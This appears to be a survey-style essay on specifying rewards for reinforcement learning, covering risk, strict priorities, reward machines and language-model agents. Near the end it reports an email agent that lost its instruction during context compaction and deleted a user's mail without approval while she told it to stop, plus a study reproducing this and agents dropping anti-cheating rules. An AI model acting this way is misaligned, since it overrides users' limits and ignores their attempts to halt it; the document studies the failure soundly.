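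In such systems a good compromise may have to unfold over time, as it did for the hotel owners. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) argues that people with different values can sometimes be served only over time, and suggests learning from turn-taking and queuing. Turn-taking is hard to represent with a weighted sum, because someone who has just had a turn has a weaker claim to the next one. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) studies utilities that are not weighted sums. It argues that the main methods for handling several rewards each deal with such effects on only one timescale, although a single decision problem can involve several.

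## Risk, strict priorities and memory: objectives beyond a Markov reward

With turn-taking, the best next step depends on who has already had a turn. Attitudes to risk also make the best choice depend on what has already happened, even for one person with a single aim, because people who already have a lot are often readier to gamble.

### Risk and what someone already has

Suppose a person values a total reward of *x* at √*x*, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A system repeatedly chooses for this person between a sure reward of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 9.

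| Total so far | Value of taking the sure 4 | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √4 = 2 | (√0 + √9)/2 = 1.5 |
| 16 | √20 ≈ 4.47 | (√16 + √25)/2 = 4.5 |

The gamble pays 4.5 on average, half a unit more than the sure reward. The square root curve becomes straighter as the total grows, so the risk matters less, and above a total of 6.125 the extra half unit outweighs the risk.

With three rounds and no starting winnings, the best plan is to gamble first. If the gamble yields 0, the system should take the sure reward twice, and if it yields 9, it should gamble twice more. This plan has an expected utility of 3.499. The best plan that doesn't depend on earlier results is to gamble once and take the sure reward twice, which has an expected utility of 3.476. The gain is small, but if the state leaves out past winnings, no Markov reward can make the better plan uniquely optimal, because every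 option has the same value after a 0 as after a 9.

Adding the running total *w* to the state fixes this. Without discounting, the reward for receiving *x* is then the gain in utility, √(*w* + *x*) − √*w*, as in Bowling and colleagues' history-dependent reward. At *w* = 16, the sure 4 earns 0.47 and the gamble earns 0.5 on average, so the reward correctly favors the gamble.

*Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (Megiddo, 2023) uses the same repair for a person with utility ln(1 + *x*) who chooses twice between a sure $400 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. If they gamble first, they should gamble again after winning and take the $400 after losing. The best plan from the start is to take the $400 both times, which has an expected utility of 6.686, compared with 6.624 for gambling first.

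Megiddo concludes that utilities from separate rounds cannot simply be added. If they could, someone who declines the gamble once would decline it in every round of a thousand, although a thousand gambles almost certainly pay more in total than a thousand sure payments. His inference that everyone would gamble if there were enough rounds fails for the exponential utility −exp(−α*x*), where α is positive and measures risk aversion. With this utility, money already in hand multiplies the utility of every option by the same positive factor, so it never changes the choice. A person who declines the gamble once should therefore decline it every time.

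Exponential risk aversion therefore needs no memory if future rewards are undiscounted. Add 1 to the utility so that a return of zero has utility zero. If a step with reward *r* comes before a return of *G*, then

1 − exp(−α(*r* + *G*)) = [1 − exp(−α*r*)] + exp(−α*r*) × [1 − exp(−α*G*)].

This is a Markov reward plus a factor times the utility of what follows, so an MDP with a variable discount can represent it.

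This workaround isn't available when the discount is fixed. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories alike, the return from one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the return from the other. The square root of a return ranks trajectories in the same order as the return itself but isn't a rescaled and shifted copy of it, so no Markov reward can produce it. The same argument rules out the exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic utilities that economists use for risk aversion.

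They leave open whether the theorem needs its lower limit on γ. It does need some lower limit, as an example with γ = 0.2 shows. Giving three actions rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produces the same ranking of all trajectories as giving them 0, 1 and 3, because the earliest difference between two trajectories always outweighs everything after it, yet the two returns are not rescaled copies of each other. This matters little in practice, where γ is usually 0.9 or more.

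The theorem also considers every sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in the environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way, the state determines the whole past, so a Markov reward can reproduce any attitude to risk. That reward would generally be wrong in another environment.

An auditor can look for this kind of preference by offering people the same two options several times and changing only what they already have.

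### Separating risk from time preference

A preference can combine an attitude to risk with a discount that changes over time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* shows how the two interact in a small grid world. The agent moves only up or right and must choose one of six targets on the diagonal. The targets take different lengths of time to reach, and all but one give one of two rewards with equal probability.

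The example has one risk-neutral agent and two risk-averse agents, which value a gamble at the sure amount whose exponential utility equals the gamble's. It also compares a fixed discount of 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *t*).

| Attitude to risk | Best target with γ = 0.8 | Best target with hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
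| Averse (α = 0.5) | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| More averse (α = 1.5) | 20 for certain, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target and both risk-averse agents choose a later one. It penalises the first few steps of delay more heavily and later steps less. The risk-neutral agent therefore takes the nearest gamble, while the risk-averse agents wait for a better worst case. A designer who adjusts the discount cannot predict whether an agent will choose an earlier or later target without knowing its attitude to risk.

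The repair adds the time and a "stock" to the state. The stock is the running total, rescaled after every step to be comparable with the rewards still to come. If *d*ₜ is the weight on a reward at step *t*,

new stock = (old stock + reward) × *d*ₜ / *d*ₜ₊₁.

The total return, valued from the start, is then always *d*ₜ times the sum of the current stock and the remaining return. For example, with a fixed discount of 0.9, a first reward of 4 becomes a stock of 4.44. If the rest of the trajectory has a return of 10, the total is 0.9 × 14.44 = 13, the same as 4 + 0.9 × 10.

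With square root utility and a fixed discount, the agent needs to track only the stock, because multiplying every total by the same number does not change which gamble has the higher expected square root. With exponential utility, it needs to track the time as well. Discounting shrinks later stakes, and the exponential curve is almost straight over small stakes, so the agent becomes nearly neutral towards risks in the distant future. The paper shows that switching to a risk-neutral policy with a fixed discount after some step loses at most α*B*²*D*²/8, where *B* is the range of the rewards and *D* is the sum of all remaining discount weights.

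The main drawback is that the system has to learn a whole distribution of returns for each combination of state, stock and time, and the stock can be any number. The exact method also needs a known, finite number of steps, and the algorithms so far handle only discrete actions.

In a simulated investment problem, agents could pay for a goal costing 100 halfway through and another costing 150 at the end. When the late goal was worth twice as much as the early one, risk-neutral agents with hyperbolic discounting bought the early goal much more often than those with a fixed discount. The difference was smaller among risk-averse agents, who tended to buy a goal as soon as they could afford it.

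### When several objectives reduce to one reward

Skalse and Abate give all the rewards the same discount, whereas Pitis's result about combined aims concerned different discounts. They allow any rule that ranks policies by their values under the separate rewards, and prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of those rewards does.

This again holds because value is linear in occupancy. If two policies have the same value under every separate reward, the rule ranks them equally, so they must also have the same value under the single reward. A linear function that is constant whenever several others are constant must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem, but it needed a separate proof because Harsanyi assumed preferences over all lotteries, whereas policies can produce only some of them.

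Suppose an airline's assistant handles two travellers, Ann and Ben, and can help one of them each turn, which gives that traveller a reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, always helping Ann gives her a value of 10 and Ben 0, and always helping Ben does the reverse. Tossing a fair coin every turn gives each of them 5. If the aim is to maximise the value of whoever is worse off, tossing the coin is the best of these policies. But any weighted sum of the two travellers' values puts the coin policy halfway between the other two, so it can never beat both.

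Skalse and Abate work out when four common rules reduce to one reward.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By the first reward, with later rewards only breaking ties | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly the opposite order |
| Worst case | By the lowest of the values | One reward gives the lowest value under every policy |
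| Targets met | By how many values reach their thresholds | No threshold separates the available policies |
| Constraint first | By the first reward up to a threshold, then by the second | The rewards rank policies alike, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy reaches it |

The worst-case condition should also allow for rewards that rank policies in the same order. If the second reward is double the first, the lower of the two values always rises with the first value, so the first reward alone ranks policies the same way as the worst-case objective.

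Apart from such cases, the rules need their own training methods. If the rule is a smooth function of the separate values, Skalse and Abate suggest changing the policy in the direction that increases that function fastest. At each moment this amounts to training on a weighted sum whose weights change with the policy. A smoothed version of the worst-case rule, for example, would give more weight to whichever traveller is currently worse off. The system must estimate a separate value for every objective, and the best policy may have to randomise or use memory, as with Ann and Ben.

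### Strict priorities and the continuity axiom

People sometimes say that one aim must come before another, however much of each is at stake. For example, an airline might insist that its assistant never disclose another passenger's data, and that helpfulness count only when choosing between options that protect this data equally well.

This preference violates the continuity axiom. It ranks a quick correct answer above a slow correct answer, and both above a disclosure. Continuity requires some gamble between the quick answer and a disclosure to be as good as the slow answer. No such gamble exists, because any chance of a disclosure makes the gamble worse than the slow answer, and without that chance it is just the quick answer, which is better.

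*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. The theorem states that if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, a utility can still represent them, but it may be a list of numbers instead of a single number. Two lists are compared lexicographically, which means by the first entry where they differ.

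Under their "Safety First" axiom, which describes the airline's case, any lottery with a positive chance of a particular terrible outcome is worse than every lottery with no chance of it. If ordinary utility theory holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers per outcome are enough to represent these preferences. A safe outcome has utility (0, *u*), where *u* is its ordinary utility, and the terrible outcome has utility (−1, 0). The expected first entry is minus the probability of the terrible outcome.

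With the further assumption that the past does not affect which future is better, Shakerinava and colleagues derive a step-by-step formula. Let *r* be the reward for an ordinary safe step, γ the factor on what follows, and (*v*₁, *v*₂) the utility of the continuation. The utility with that step in front is

(*v*₁, (1 + *v*₁)*r* + γ*v*₂).

The term 1 + *v*₁ is the probability that the continuation stays safe. Suppose a message worth 5 comes before a continuation with a 2% risk of disclosure and a second entry of 3, and γ = 0.9. The total utility is (−0.02, 0.98 × 5 + 0.9 × 3) = (−0.02, 7.6). An MDP with rewards of this kind is called a lexicographic MDP. In general, each reward is a list of *d* numbers, and the discount is a matrix that lets higher-priority entries affect lower-priority ones but not the reverse.

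Designers more often handle safety with a penalty or a limit on risk, and the two can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the assistant can use a slow method worth 4 with no risk, or a quick one worth 10 that leads to a disclosure 2% of the time.

- With a penalty for each disclosure, the slow method wins if the penalty is above 300. If the risk of the quick method were 0.001%, the penalty would have to be above 600,000, so no single penalty works for every risk.
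- With a limit of 1% on the risk, the best policy chooses between the methods by tossing a fair coin. It is worth 7 and uses up the whole permitted risk.
- With a strict priority, the assistant always uses the slow method.

In a known, finite environment, a large enough penalty can still pick out the right deterministic policy. There are finitely many such policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in risk between them. The designer can set the penalty based on this difference, but only if they know it.

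Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite MDP with strict priorities (a lexicographic MDP), like an ordinary finite MDP, has a deterministic policy that depends only on the present state and is best from every starting state. Under a limit on risk, the best policy may instead have to randomise, as it does here, and may depend on where the process starts. The proof for lexicographic MDPs assumes that every entry of the utility has a discount below 1. The theorem therefore does not directly cover the safety formula above, which does not discount its first entry because a later disclosure is as bad as one now.

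The most serious drawback of a strict priority is that no benefit to a lower objective can justify even a tiny sacrifice in a higher one. If every reply carries a one-in-a-billion risk of disclosure and closing the chat carries none, the best policy is to close every chat. Nobody can reliably estimate risks that small, so errors in the estimates could determine which policy is chosen. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that aims which nobody would trade off may be rare in practice, and that optimisation remains difficult. They mention earlier work by Kyle Wray and others that allows some slack in each objective, so a policy can fall slightly short on one to do better on the next. That is probably closer to what the airline wants, but it reintroduces the trade-off that the strict priority was supposed to exclude.

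### Preferences about what remains possible

Some preferences depend on both what happens and what could happen. For example, a traveller may be glad to switch to an earlier flight as long as they could switch back, even if they never do.

Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal. They define a modal reward as a function *R*(*s*, *a*, *P*) of the state, the action and the environment's transition function *P*. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A modal reward could give 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering any state with no route back to the start. Nobody can compute this reward from the trajectory alone, because it does not show which other routes were available.

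In any one environment, an ordinary reward can replace the modal reward, since the designer can compute the modal reward's values for that environment and use them directly. But no single ordinary reward works in all environments unless the dependence on *P* makes no difference to the ranking of policies. This is true almost by definition, so the question is whether actual tasks depend on *P* in a way that changes the ranking.

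A traveller's preference between two policies can depend on an action that neither policy takes. Suppose two airlines use the same assistant, with the states "original flight" and "new flight" and an action called "undo". At the first airline, "undo" restores the original booking, and at the second it does nothing. One policy keeps the original flight, and the other switches to the new flight and then waits. The traveller prefers switching at the first airline and keeping the original flight at the second. Since neither policy uses "undo", each has the same return at both airlines under any ordinary reward, so no such reward can rank the two policies correctly at both.

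The fix is either to give the training method a model of which states are reachable or to record reachability in the state, for example with a label that marks a booking as reversible. Skalse and Abate object that listing every state with a way back requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning. Their objection is good for a robot in an unfamiliar building, but weaker for an airline whose fare rules already specify which changes are reversible.

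Modal tasks may also be safer when training and deployment differ. A simulator can underestimate how easily a risky situation turns into an accident. Learning to avoid states close to danger gives a robot some margin for this error, which it would lack if it had learned only to avoid the accidents in the simulator.

### Reward machines for order and memory

Many instructions concern the order of events. For example, the assistant should check a traveller's identity before changing a booking, but a state that records only whether the chat is open cannot show whether the check has taken place. The same problem arises in the task of apologising exactly once.

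A reward machine is a finite automaton that records the missing part of the past. It has a fixed list of internal states and a rule for moving between them. After each step in the environment, the machine moves to its next state and supplies the reward for that step. A machine for the identity check needs three states: "not checked", "checked" and "finished". The rewards are invented, and for simplicity every traveller passes the check.

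| Machine state | What the assistant does | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not checked | Asks for proof of identity | Checked | −1 |
| Not checked | Changes the booking | Finished | −5 |
| Checked | Asks for proof of identity | Checked | −1 |
| Checked | Changes the booking | Finished | 10 |

At γ = 0.9, asking once and then changing the booking returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, changing it straight away returns −5, and asking forever returns −10. The desired policy is now the only optimal one.

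The reward is Markov on pairs of an environment state and a machine state, so standard algorithms work without modification as long as the policy receives both. But pairing enlarges the state space, giving up to 3,000 pairs for an environment with 1,000 states and a machine with three. A machine that tracks which of five checks the assistant has completed needs 32 states, and one that also records their order needs 326. Because its memory is finite, a machine can count questions up to a fixed limit but cannot store a total that grows forever.

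### How the formalisms compare

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 formalisms, or ways of stating an objective. One formalism ranks at least as high as another if, in every finite environment, it can express every ordering of policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. No commonly used formalism ranks highest, and each of the five below can express some ordering that the other four cannot.

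| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | By the expected discounted reward from the machine | A tiny change in the policy can change the score only slightly |
| Linear temporal logic | By the probability that a formula about the whole trajectory is true | Each trajectory is simply true or false, with no degrees |
| Limit average reward | By the average reward per step in the long run | Differences that last only a finite time do not count |
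| Regularised reward | By the discounted reward minus a penalty that depends on the action probabilities | It cannot reward combinations of actions in different states |
| Outer nonlinear reward | By a function of the expected return | Policies with the same expected return must tie |

Linear temporal logic builds its formulas from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One example is "never disclose data", applied to an assistant that runs forever. If the probability of a disclosure at each step is some fixed positive number, however small, a disclosure eventually happens with certainty and the policy scores 0. If the probability is zero, the policy scores 1. A discounted reward cannot produce this jump from 0 to 1. But the formula gives the same score to a policy that discloses data once and one that does so every day.

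The outer nonlinear reward is useful for targets. A company may want its assistant to resolve at least 90% of requests and see no benefit in going higher. If the expected return equals the share of requests resolved, a function that is 1 at or above the target and 0 below it expresses this preference. The square root example instead applies its function to each total before averaging. Applying the square root after averaging would leave the ranking by expected return unchanged, because a higher expected return always has a higher square root.

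Functions that assign any number to each whole trajectory and then average rank higher. They can express Markov rewards, reward machines, temporal logic and limit averages, but not regularised rewards or targets for the expected return. Arbitrary functions of a policy's occupancy can express all of these. A direct ordering of all policies ranks highest, and can express every objective because it lists the policies in order of preference.

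Some results high in the ranking depend on tricks that would not work in practice. In theory, applying a function to a single Markov return is as expressive as scoring whole trajectories, because the designer can encode the entire past in the digits of the return. With γ = 0.1, rewards of 3, 1 and 4 give a return of 3.14, and a function could recover all three steps from it. A computer that stores about 16 digits would lose the rest of a longer trajectory. Similarly, combining several rewards is as expressive as using any function of occupancy only if the designer can use a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and 3 actions, that takes 1,200 rewards.

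Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms in their ranking is tractable in general, but they do not prove this and say they have not assessed the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability. Their ranking therefore compares what the formalisms can express and leaves open whether anyone could train a system on the resulting objectives.

It also covers only policies that depend on the current state alone, which is a serious restriction for tasks involving memory. Two policies that use the past differently can have the same occupancy, but a reward machine can distinguish them. So if policies can depend on the past, orderings based on occupancy, which are near the top of the published ranking, can no longer express everything that reward machines can.

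Many purposes do not require such general objectives. If only finitely many trajectories are possible and people judge policies by the lotteries over them, any ranking that satisfies the vNM axioms can be represented by the expected value of a function that assigns a number to each trajectory. Strict priorities cannot be represented this way because they violate continuity, nor can targets for the expected return, because they violate independence. A designer who considers both axioms reasonable for the task can therefore limit the search to functions of the trajectory, and then determine how little memory is enough to compute them step by step.

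Learning such objectives from people is harder than writing them down. Subramani and colleagues note that many methods for learning rewards assume a Markov reward, and they found only preliminary work on learning reward machines, temporal formulas or limit averages. If the true preference depends on something the learned reward cannot represent, collecting more comparisons from people will not correct the mismatch.

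The table includes the failures from earlier sections.

| Sign of failure | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The choice between two gambles depends on what has already come in | Add the running total to the state, and the time if necessary | A continuous quantity to track, and often a whole distribution of returns to learn |
| The value of delay differs between states or actions | Let the discount vary | Two numbers to set for every state and action |
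| Aims discount the future at different rates | Store a current weight for each aim | A separate reward and discount for each aim, and early preferences that bind later ones |
| The worst-off person or a minimum standard decides | Combine the separate values with a nonlinear rule | Special training methods, and policies that may have to randomise or remember |
| No amount of one aim makes up for any loss of another | Use a lexicographic MDP | Tiny differences in the first aim override everything else |
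| People care whether something remains possible | Use a modal reward, or record in the state what is reachable | A reliable model of the environment |
| The right action depends on the order of events or on an earlier choice | Add a reward machine or enlarge the state directly | More states, and a designer who knows which events matter |

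## Writing a language task as a decision process

When a Markov reward cannot express a preference, most fixes add some record of the past to the state. In a conversation, the full transcript so far is already such a record. Whether a Markov reward can fit people's preferences in a language task therefore depends largely on how much of the transcript the designer includes in the state and passes to the reward model.

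### Four formulations

Suppose a traveller writes to an airline's assistant, "My flight to Lyon was cancelled." A designer can treat the assistant's whole response as a single choice that ends the episode. This is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the system observes a situation, chooses once and receives a reward. The designer can also treat each token, or each reply in a longer conversation, as a choice. If the assistant can look up flights and change bookings, the decision process must also include an environment outside the text.

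| Component | One choice per response | One choice per token | One choice per turn | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the tokens written so far | The transcript up to the user's latest message | The text and the world outside it, such as bookings and files |
| What the model receives | The state | The state | The state | Messages and tool results, which reveal part of the state |
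| Action | The whole response | The next token | The whole reply | A message or a tool call |
| Next state | None, because the episode ends | The old state with the token added | The old state with the reply and the user's next message added | Whatever the action and outside events bring about |
| Source of chance | Which prompt arrives | Which prompt arrives | The user's messages | Tool results, users' replies and other people's actions |
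| Reward | One score for the response | One score after the last token, usually with a penalty at each token for departing from the original model | A score after each turn, or one at the end | A score for finishing the task, sometimes with smaller ones for progress |
| Discount | Irrelevant | Usually 1 | The designer's choice | Usually below 1 |

The model's random sampling is part of the policy, so the table leaves it out. The single-response and agent columns follow *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models that act over many steps. The token column follows *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), and the turn column follows *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

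The bandit formulation can be used for a long conversation if the prompt includes everything said so far. But the episode still ends with the next reply, so the formulation doesn't model what the user does afterwards. A clarifying question delays the answer but helps later in the conversation. In a bandit, the reward reflects that later benefit only if the raters imagine the rest of the conversation and score the question accordingly.

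The choice between tokens and turns as steps mostly affects learning. Li and colleagues point out that if each token is a step, the state grows by one token at a time within a reply, then by a whole block of text when the user or a tool responds. They argue that this difference makes it harder to train the critic, a network that estimates future reward. Treating each turn as a step worked better in their experiments with a simulated web shop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. But both formulations keep the full text in the state, so they can express the same preferences over finished conversations.

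The agent formulation needs the most care. Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's actions into text and tool use, and state that text leaves the environment unchanged. This is reasonable for the agent's private notes, but a message to the traveller changes what the traveller knows and writes next. If the designer took the division literally, then in the model, asking the traveller a question would have no effect on anything that follows.

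Their formulation also has the agent choose each action from the current observation alone. If the latest tool result is "3 seats left", the agent also needs to know which flight it asked about. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead makes the policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions. In *Agent Lightning* (2025), the observation is the entire input to one call of the model, and the action is its entire output. This works as well as using the history if the software includes the history in the input.

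*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates the formulation with a text adventure game. The agent writes "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden. This text describes only a small part of the game's world. The model writes one token at a time, but the game can only carry out complete commands, so rewards arrive only after a full command.

### What is hidden in the token-level POMDP

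Lambert and colleagues describe language generation as a POMDP with one step per token. The observation is the history of tokens, and the action is the next token. They introduce a state that the agent "receives as an observation", but don't specify what the state contains besides the text. They also list the symbol that usually stands for the observation function, but don't define it.

The definition of the reward is also ambiguous about what counts as an action. They write the reward as a function of the state and the next token, but the reward model scores only the finished sequence, which they then call the action. They conclude that the problem is a contextual bandit because the discount is 1 and there is no reward before the end.

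If nothing outside the text affects the score or the next observation, the next transcript is the old one with a token added, and the reward model computes its score from the transcript alone. The designer can then delete the hidden state without changing any policy's value. The result is the fully observed token MDP shown in the table.

A genuine POMDP requires a hidden variable that affects the reward or later observations, such as what the traveller wants. Even then, the full transcript remains a Markov state for the purpose of choosing actions. Let *b*(*s* | *h*) be the probability of hidden state *s* given transcript *h*. The expected reward for action *a* is

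*R*(*h*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*s* | *h*) *R*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum is over all hidden states. The probabilities of the next observation also depend only on *h* and *a*. Suppose the transcript makes it 70% likely that the traveller wants a new date, and offering one is worth 10 if so and 0 otherwise. The transcript-level reward for the offer is then 7. A designer who puts the probability at 50% would write 5.

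Partial observability makes language tasks harder to specify because the correct reward for a transcript depends on the probabilities of facts that the transcript doesn't settle, and the designer or the raters have to estimate those probabilities correctly. Partial observability alone doesn't prevent a Markov reward from fitting.

Lambert and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Abel and colleagues for the claim, but that paper covers only fully observed processes. Abel and colleagues mention that the person setting a task may know far more about it than the learning agent can perceive. They also suggest that a reward may fail to convey a task stated in natural language, because rewards and language differ in their level of abstraction. Both comments are relevant to language tasks, but neither is a theorem about hidden states.

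### When the transcript removes the limit

In the bandit formulation, the designer can assign any number to each response to a prompt. If people's preferences over lotteries of responses satisfy the four vNM axioms, their utility function is itself a Markov reward. The further axioms about what happens when one step precedes another do not apply, because there is only one step.

Using the full transcript as the state has the same effect over many steps. Each transcript can arise in only one way, so the possible conversations form a tree. The designer can withhold the reward until the conversation ends and then set it equal to the utility of the finished transcript. If the discount factor is fixed at 0.9 and the reward comes after three earlier steps, dividing the reward by 0.9³ = 0.729 cancels the discounting.

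The failures involving the airline's assistant then disappear. A reward can score exactly one apology higher than none or two, because the final transcript contains both messages. It can also penalize a third question more than a second, because the transcript shows how many questions came before.

The drawback is an enormous state space. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens. People will never compare more than a tiny fraction of them, so the designer must rely on a reward model to generalise correctly from that fraction. Training may therefore fail to find a suitable Markov reward, even though one exists.

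### An instruction that reverses a preference

The limit applies again if the designer sums scores that depend only on the latest turn. Suppose a traveller first tells the assistant which language to answer in, French or English, and the assistant acknowledges the instruction. The traveller then sends only a flight number, which looks the same in both languages, and the assistant can reply in either.

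Let *f* and *e* be the opening turns with the French and the English instruction, and let *x* and *y* be the following turn with a French and an English reply. People prefer *f* followed by *x* to *f* followed by *y*, but they prefer *e* followed by *y* to *e* followed by *x*. The return from *f* followed by *x* is *r*(*f*) + γ(*f*)*r*(*x*), and the others have the same form. The two preferences therefore require

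γ(*f*) [*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)] > 0 and γ(*e*) [*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)] < 0.

The bracketed expression is the same in both, so one discount would have to be positive and the other negative. Non-negative discounts therefore cannot work, even if the designer may choose a different one after each opening. The preference violates what Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference.

A negative discount would fix the choice of language but reverse the other preferences about the reply. For example, if a polite reply scores higher than a rude one, a negative discount after the English instruction would make the rude reply score higher for English speakers.

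Suppose 70% of travellers ask for English and the comparisons of isolated final turns reflect this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the English reply then scores ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than the French one. A model trained to maximise this score replies to everyone in English, which is wrong for 30% of travellers. Even if the model has the full transcript, including the instruction, using it to choose the language would not raise the score.

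The simplest fix is to give the reward model the full transcript. A designer could instead store only the requested language and pass it to the reward model at every turn. This is a small reward machine. It needs much less text than the full transcript, but it covers only the instructions the designer anticipated.

### Rewards for each turn

Rewarding individual turns doesn't have to cause this problem. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), each turn has its own reward, but the state includes all earlier turns. The accuracy reward is 0 until the last turn, when it is 1 for a correct final answer. In *VETTA*, the environment also returns a reward after each turn, and the agents receive the task instruction and earlier interactions, as far as the context includes them.

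Designers use turn-level rewards because a single score at the end gives little information about what went wrong. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failed attempt may contain many useful tool calls before one fatal mistake, but training on the outcome alone penalises them all equally. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, describes several alternatives. One combines different kinds of reward and matches them to different kinds of action, and another uses a language model to judge each turn.

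An auditor should check what such a judge receives as input. If it receives only the latest turn, it will fail on the language example. But even a judge with the full transcript can give scores that add up to a bad total. If it gives each well-written reply 0.8, a conversation that solves the problem in two replies earns 1.6 without discounting, while one that takes five equally well-written replies earns 4. Each score is sensible, but adding them rewards the assistant for prolonging the conversation.

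To avoid this, the designer can reward changes in a score instead of the score itself. Let Φ be an estimate of how well the conversation is going, and suppose it rises from 0.2 to 0.5, stays there for a turn and then rises to 0.9. The rewards are 0.3, 0 and 0.4, so the turn that leaves Φ unchanged earns nothing. The rewards sum to 0.7, the last estimate minus the first, because the intermediate estimates cancel. This is called telescoping, and one component of Tao and colleagues' turn-level reward telescopes across redundant tool calls.

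Telescoping also lets the designer add hints for learning without changing the preference. If Φ is zero for every finished transcript, adding the change in Φ at each turn to that turn's reward shifts the undiscounted total by the same amount for all conversations with the same opening, so their order stays the same. Many different sets of turn rewards therefore produce the same comparisons between finished conversations, so those comparisons cannot determine the reward for each turn.

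### Shortened and summarised contexts

All this assumes that the system keeps the full transcript. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's transcript exceeds the window, its software replaces the transcript with a summary or selected parts of it, which is called context compaction. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, whatever compaction discards is unavailable to the model later in the session.

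Methods differ in what they keep of the history. *CompactionRL* (2026) keeps the latest turns unchanged and adds a summary of the goal, completed actions, unresolved errors and likely next steps. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes summarising old tool results once the context passes 80,000 tokens, or discarding some or all of the history. *IterResearch* (2025) rebuilds a research agent's state at every step from the question, an evolving report, and the last action and its result.

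*IterResearch* presents this reconstruction as adhering to the MDP format. The next state does depend only on the present state and the new result, but people's preferences may still depend on something the report left out. The right standard is Pitis's condition that two histories can be merged only if people rank all possible continuations the same way after either one. A summary that omits the requested language fails this condition because it merges the French and English conversations.

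The problem depends on which part of the system receives the summary. If the reward model scores only the compacted context, no reward function defined on that context can express the preference. If the reward model has the full transcript and only the assistant works from the summary, the preference can be expressed, but the assistant cannot reliably act on the preference. In that case, training can still help if it also teaches the system to write better summaries.

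In February 2026 Summer Yue, a user of the agent OpenClaw, described a failure of this kind in an account that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. The agent kept clearing her inbox while she sent it messages telling it to stop.

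In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the situation in 100 simulated sessions with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so forgetting explains much of the problem but not all.

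They then tested several compaction methods on a wider range of constraints, such as showing drafts before sending them. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. The test may exaggerate the loss, because some of its contexts join more than a hundred unrelated conversations, with the constraint at the very beginning. But even when constraints occurred naturally in programming tasks, no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Extracting constraints separately and attaching them to the summary preserved over 90% in the three main scenarios. In decision-process terms, this augments the state with a memory of the user's standing instructions.

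Ordinary performance tests can miss the loss of instructions when an agent's context is compacted into a summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt command-line programs under three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one rule on average, and about two were missing after the tenth. Yet for the two models with million-token context windows, compacting earlier or later made little difference to task scores. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the context. This part of the study covers just two programs, so the exact rates are uncertain. In real sessions between users and programming agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as specifications of what to build.

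A full transcript makes the right policy possible, but a model may make poor use of it, so keeping all of it isn't always best. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent filled in expense reports through a series of forms. It itemised everything in 71.0% of tasks with the full context, and in 91.6% with the last five tool calls and a short summary, partly because old copies of the forms no longer misled it.

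Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, derive a limit on how much value a summary can lose. Let *H* be the full history, *z* the summary, and *V*(*H*) and *V*(*z*) the best expected returns achievable with each. Let *Y* be whatever matters for the task, *R* the largest possible size of a reward, and *I* the most information about *Y*, at any step, that the history contains and the summary lacks. Then, on average over the situations that arise,

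|*V*(*H*) − *V*(*z*)| ≤ √2 *R* √*I* / (1 − γ)².

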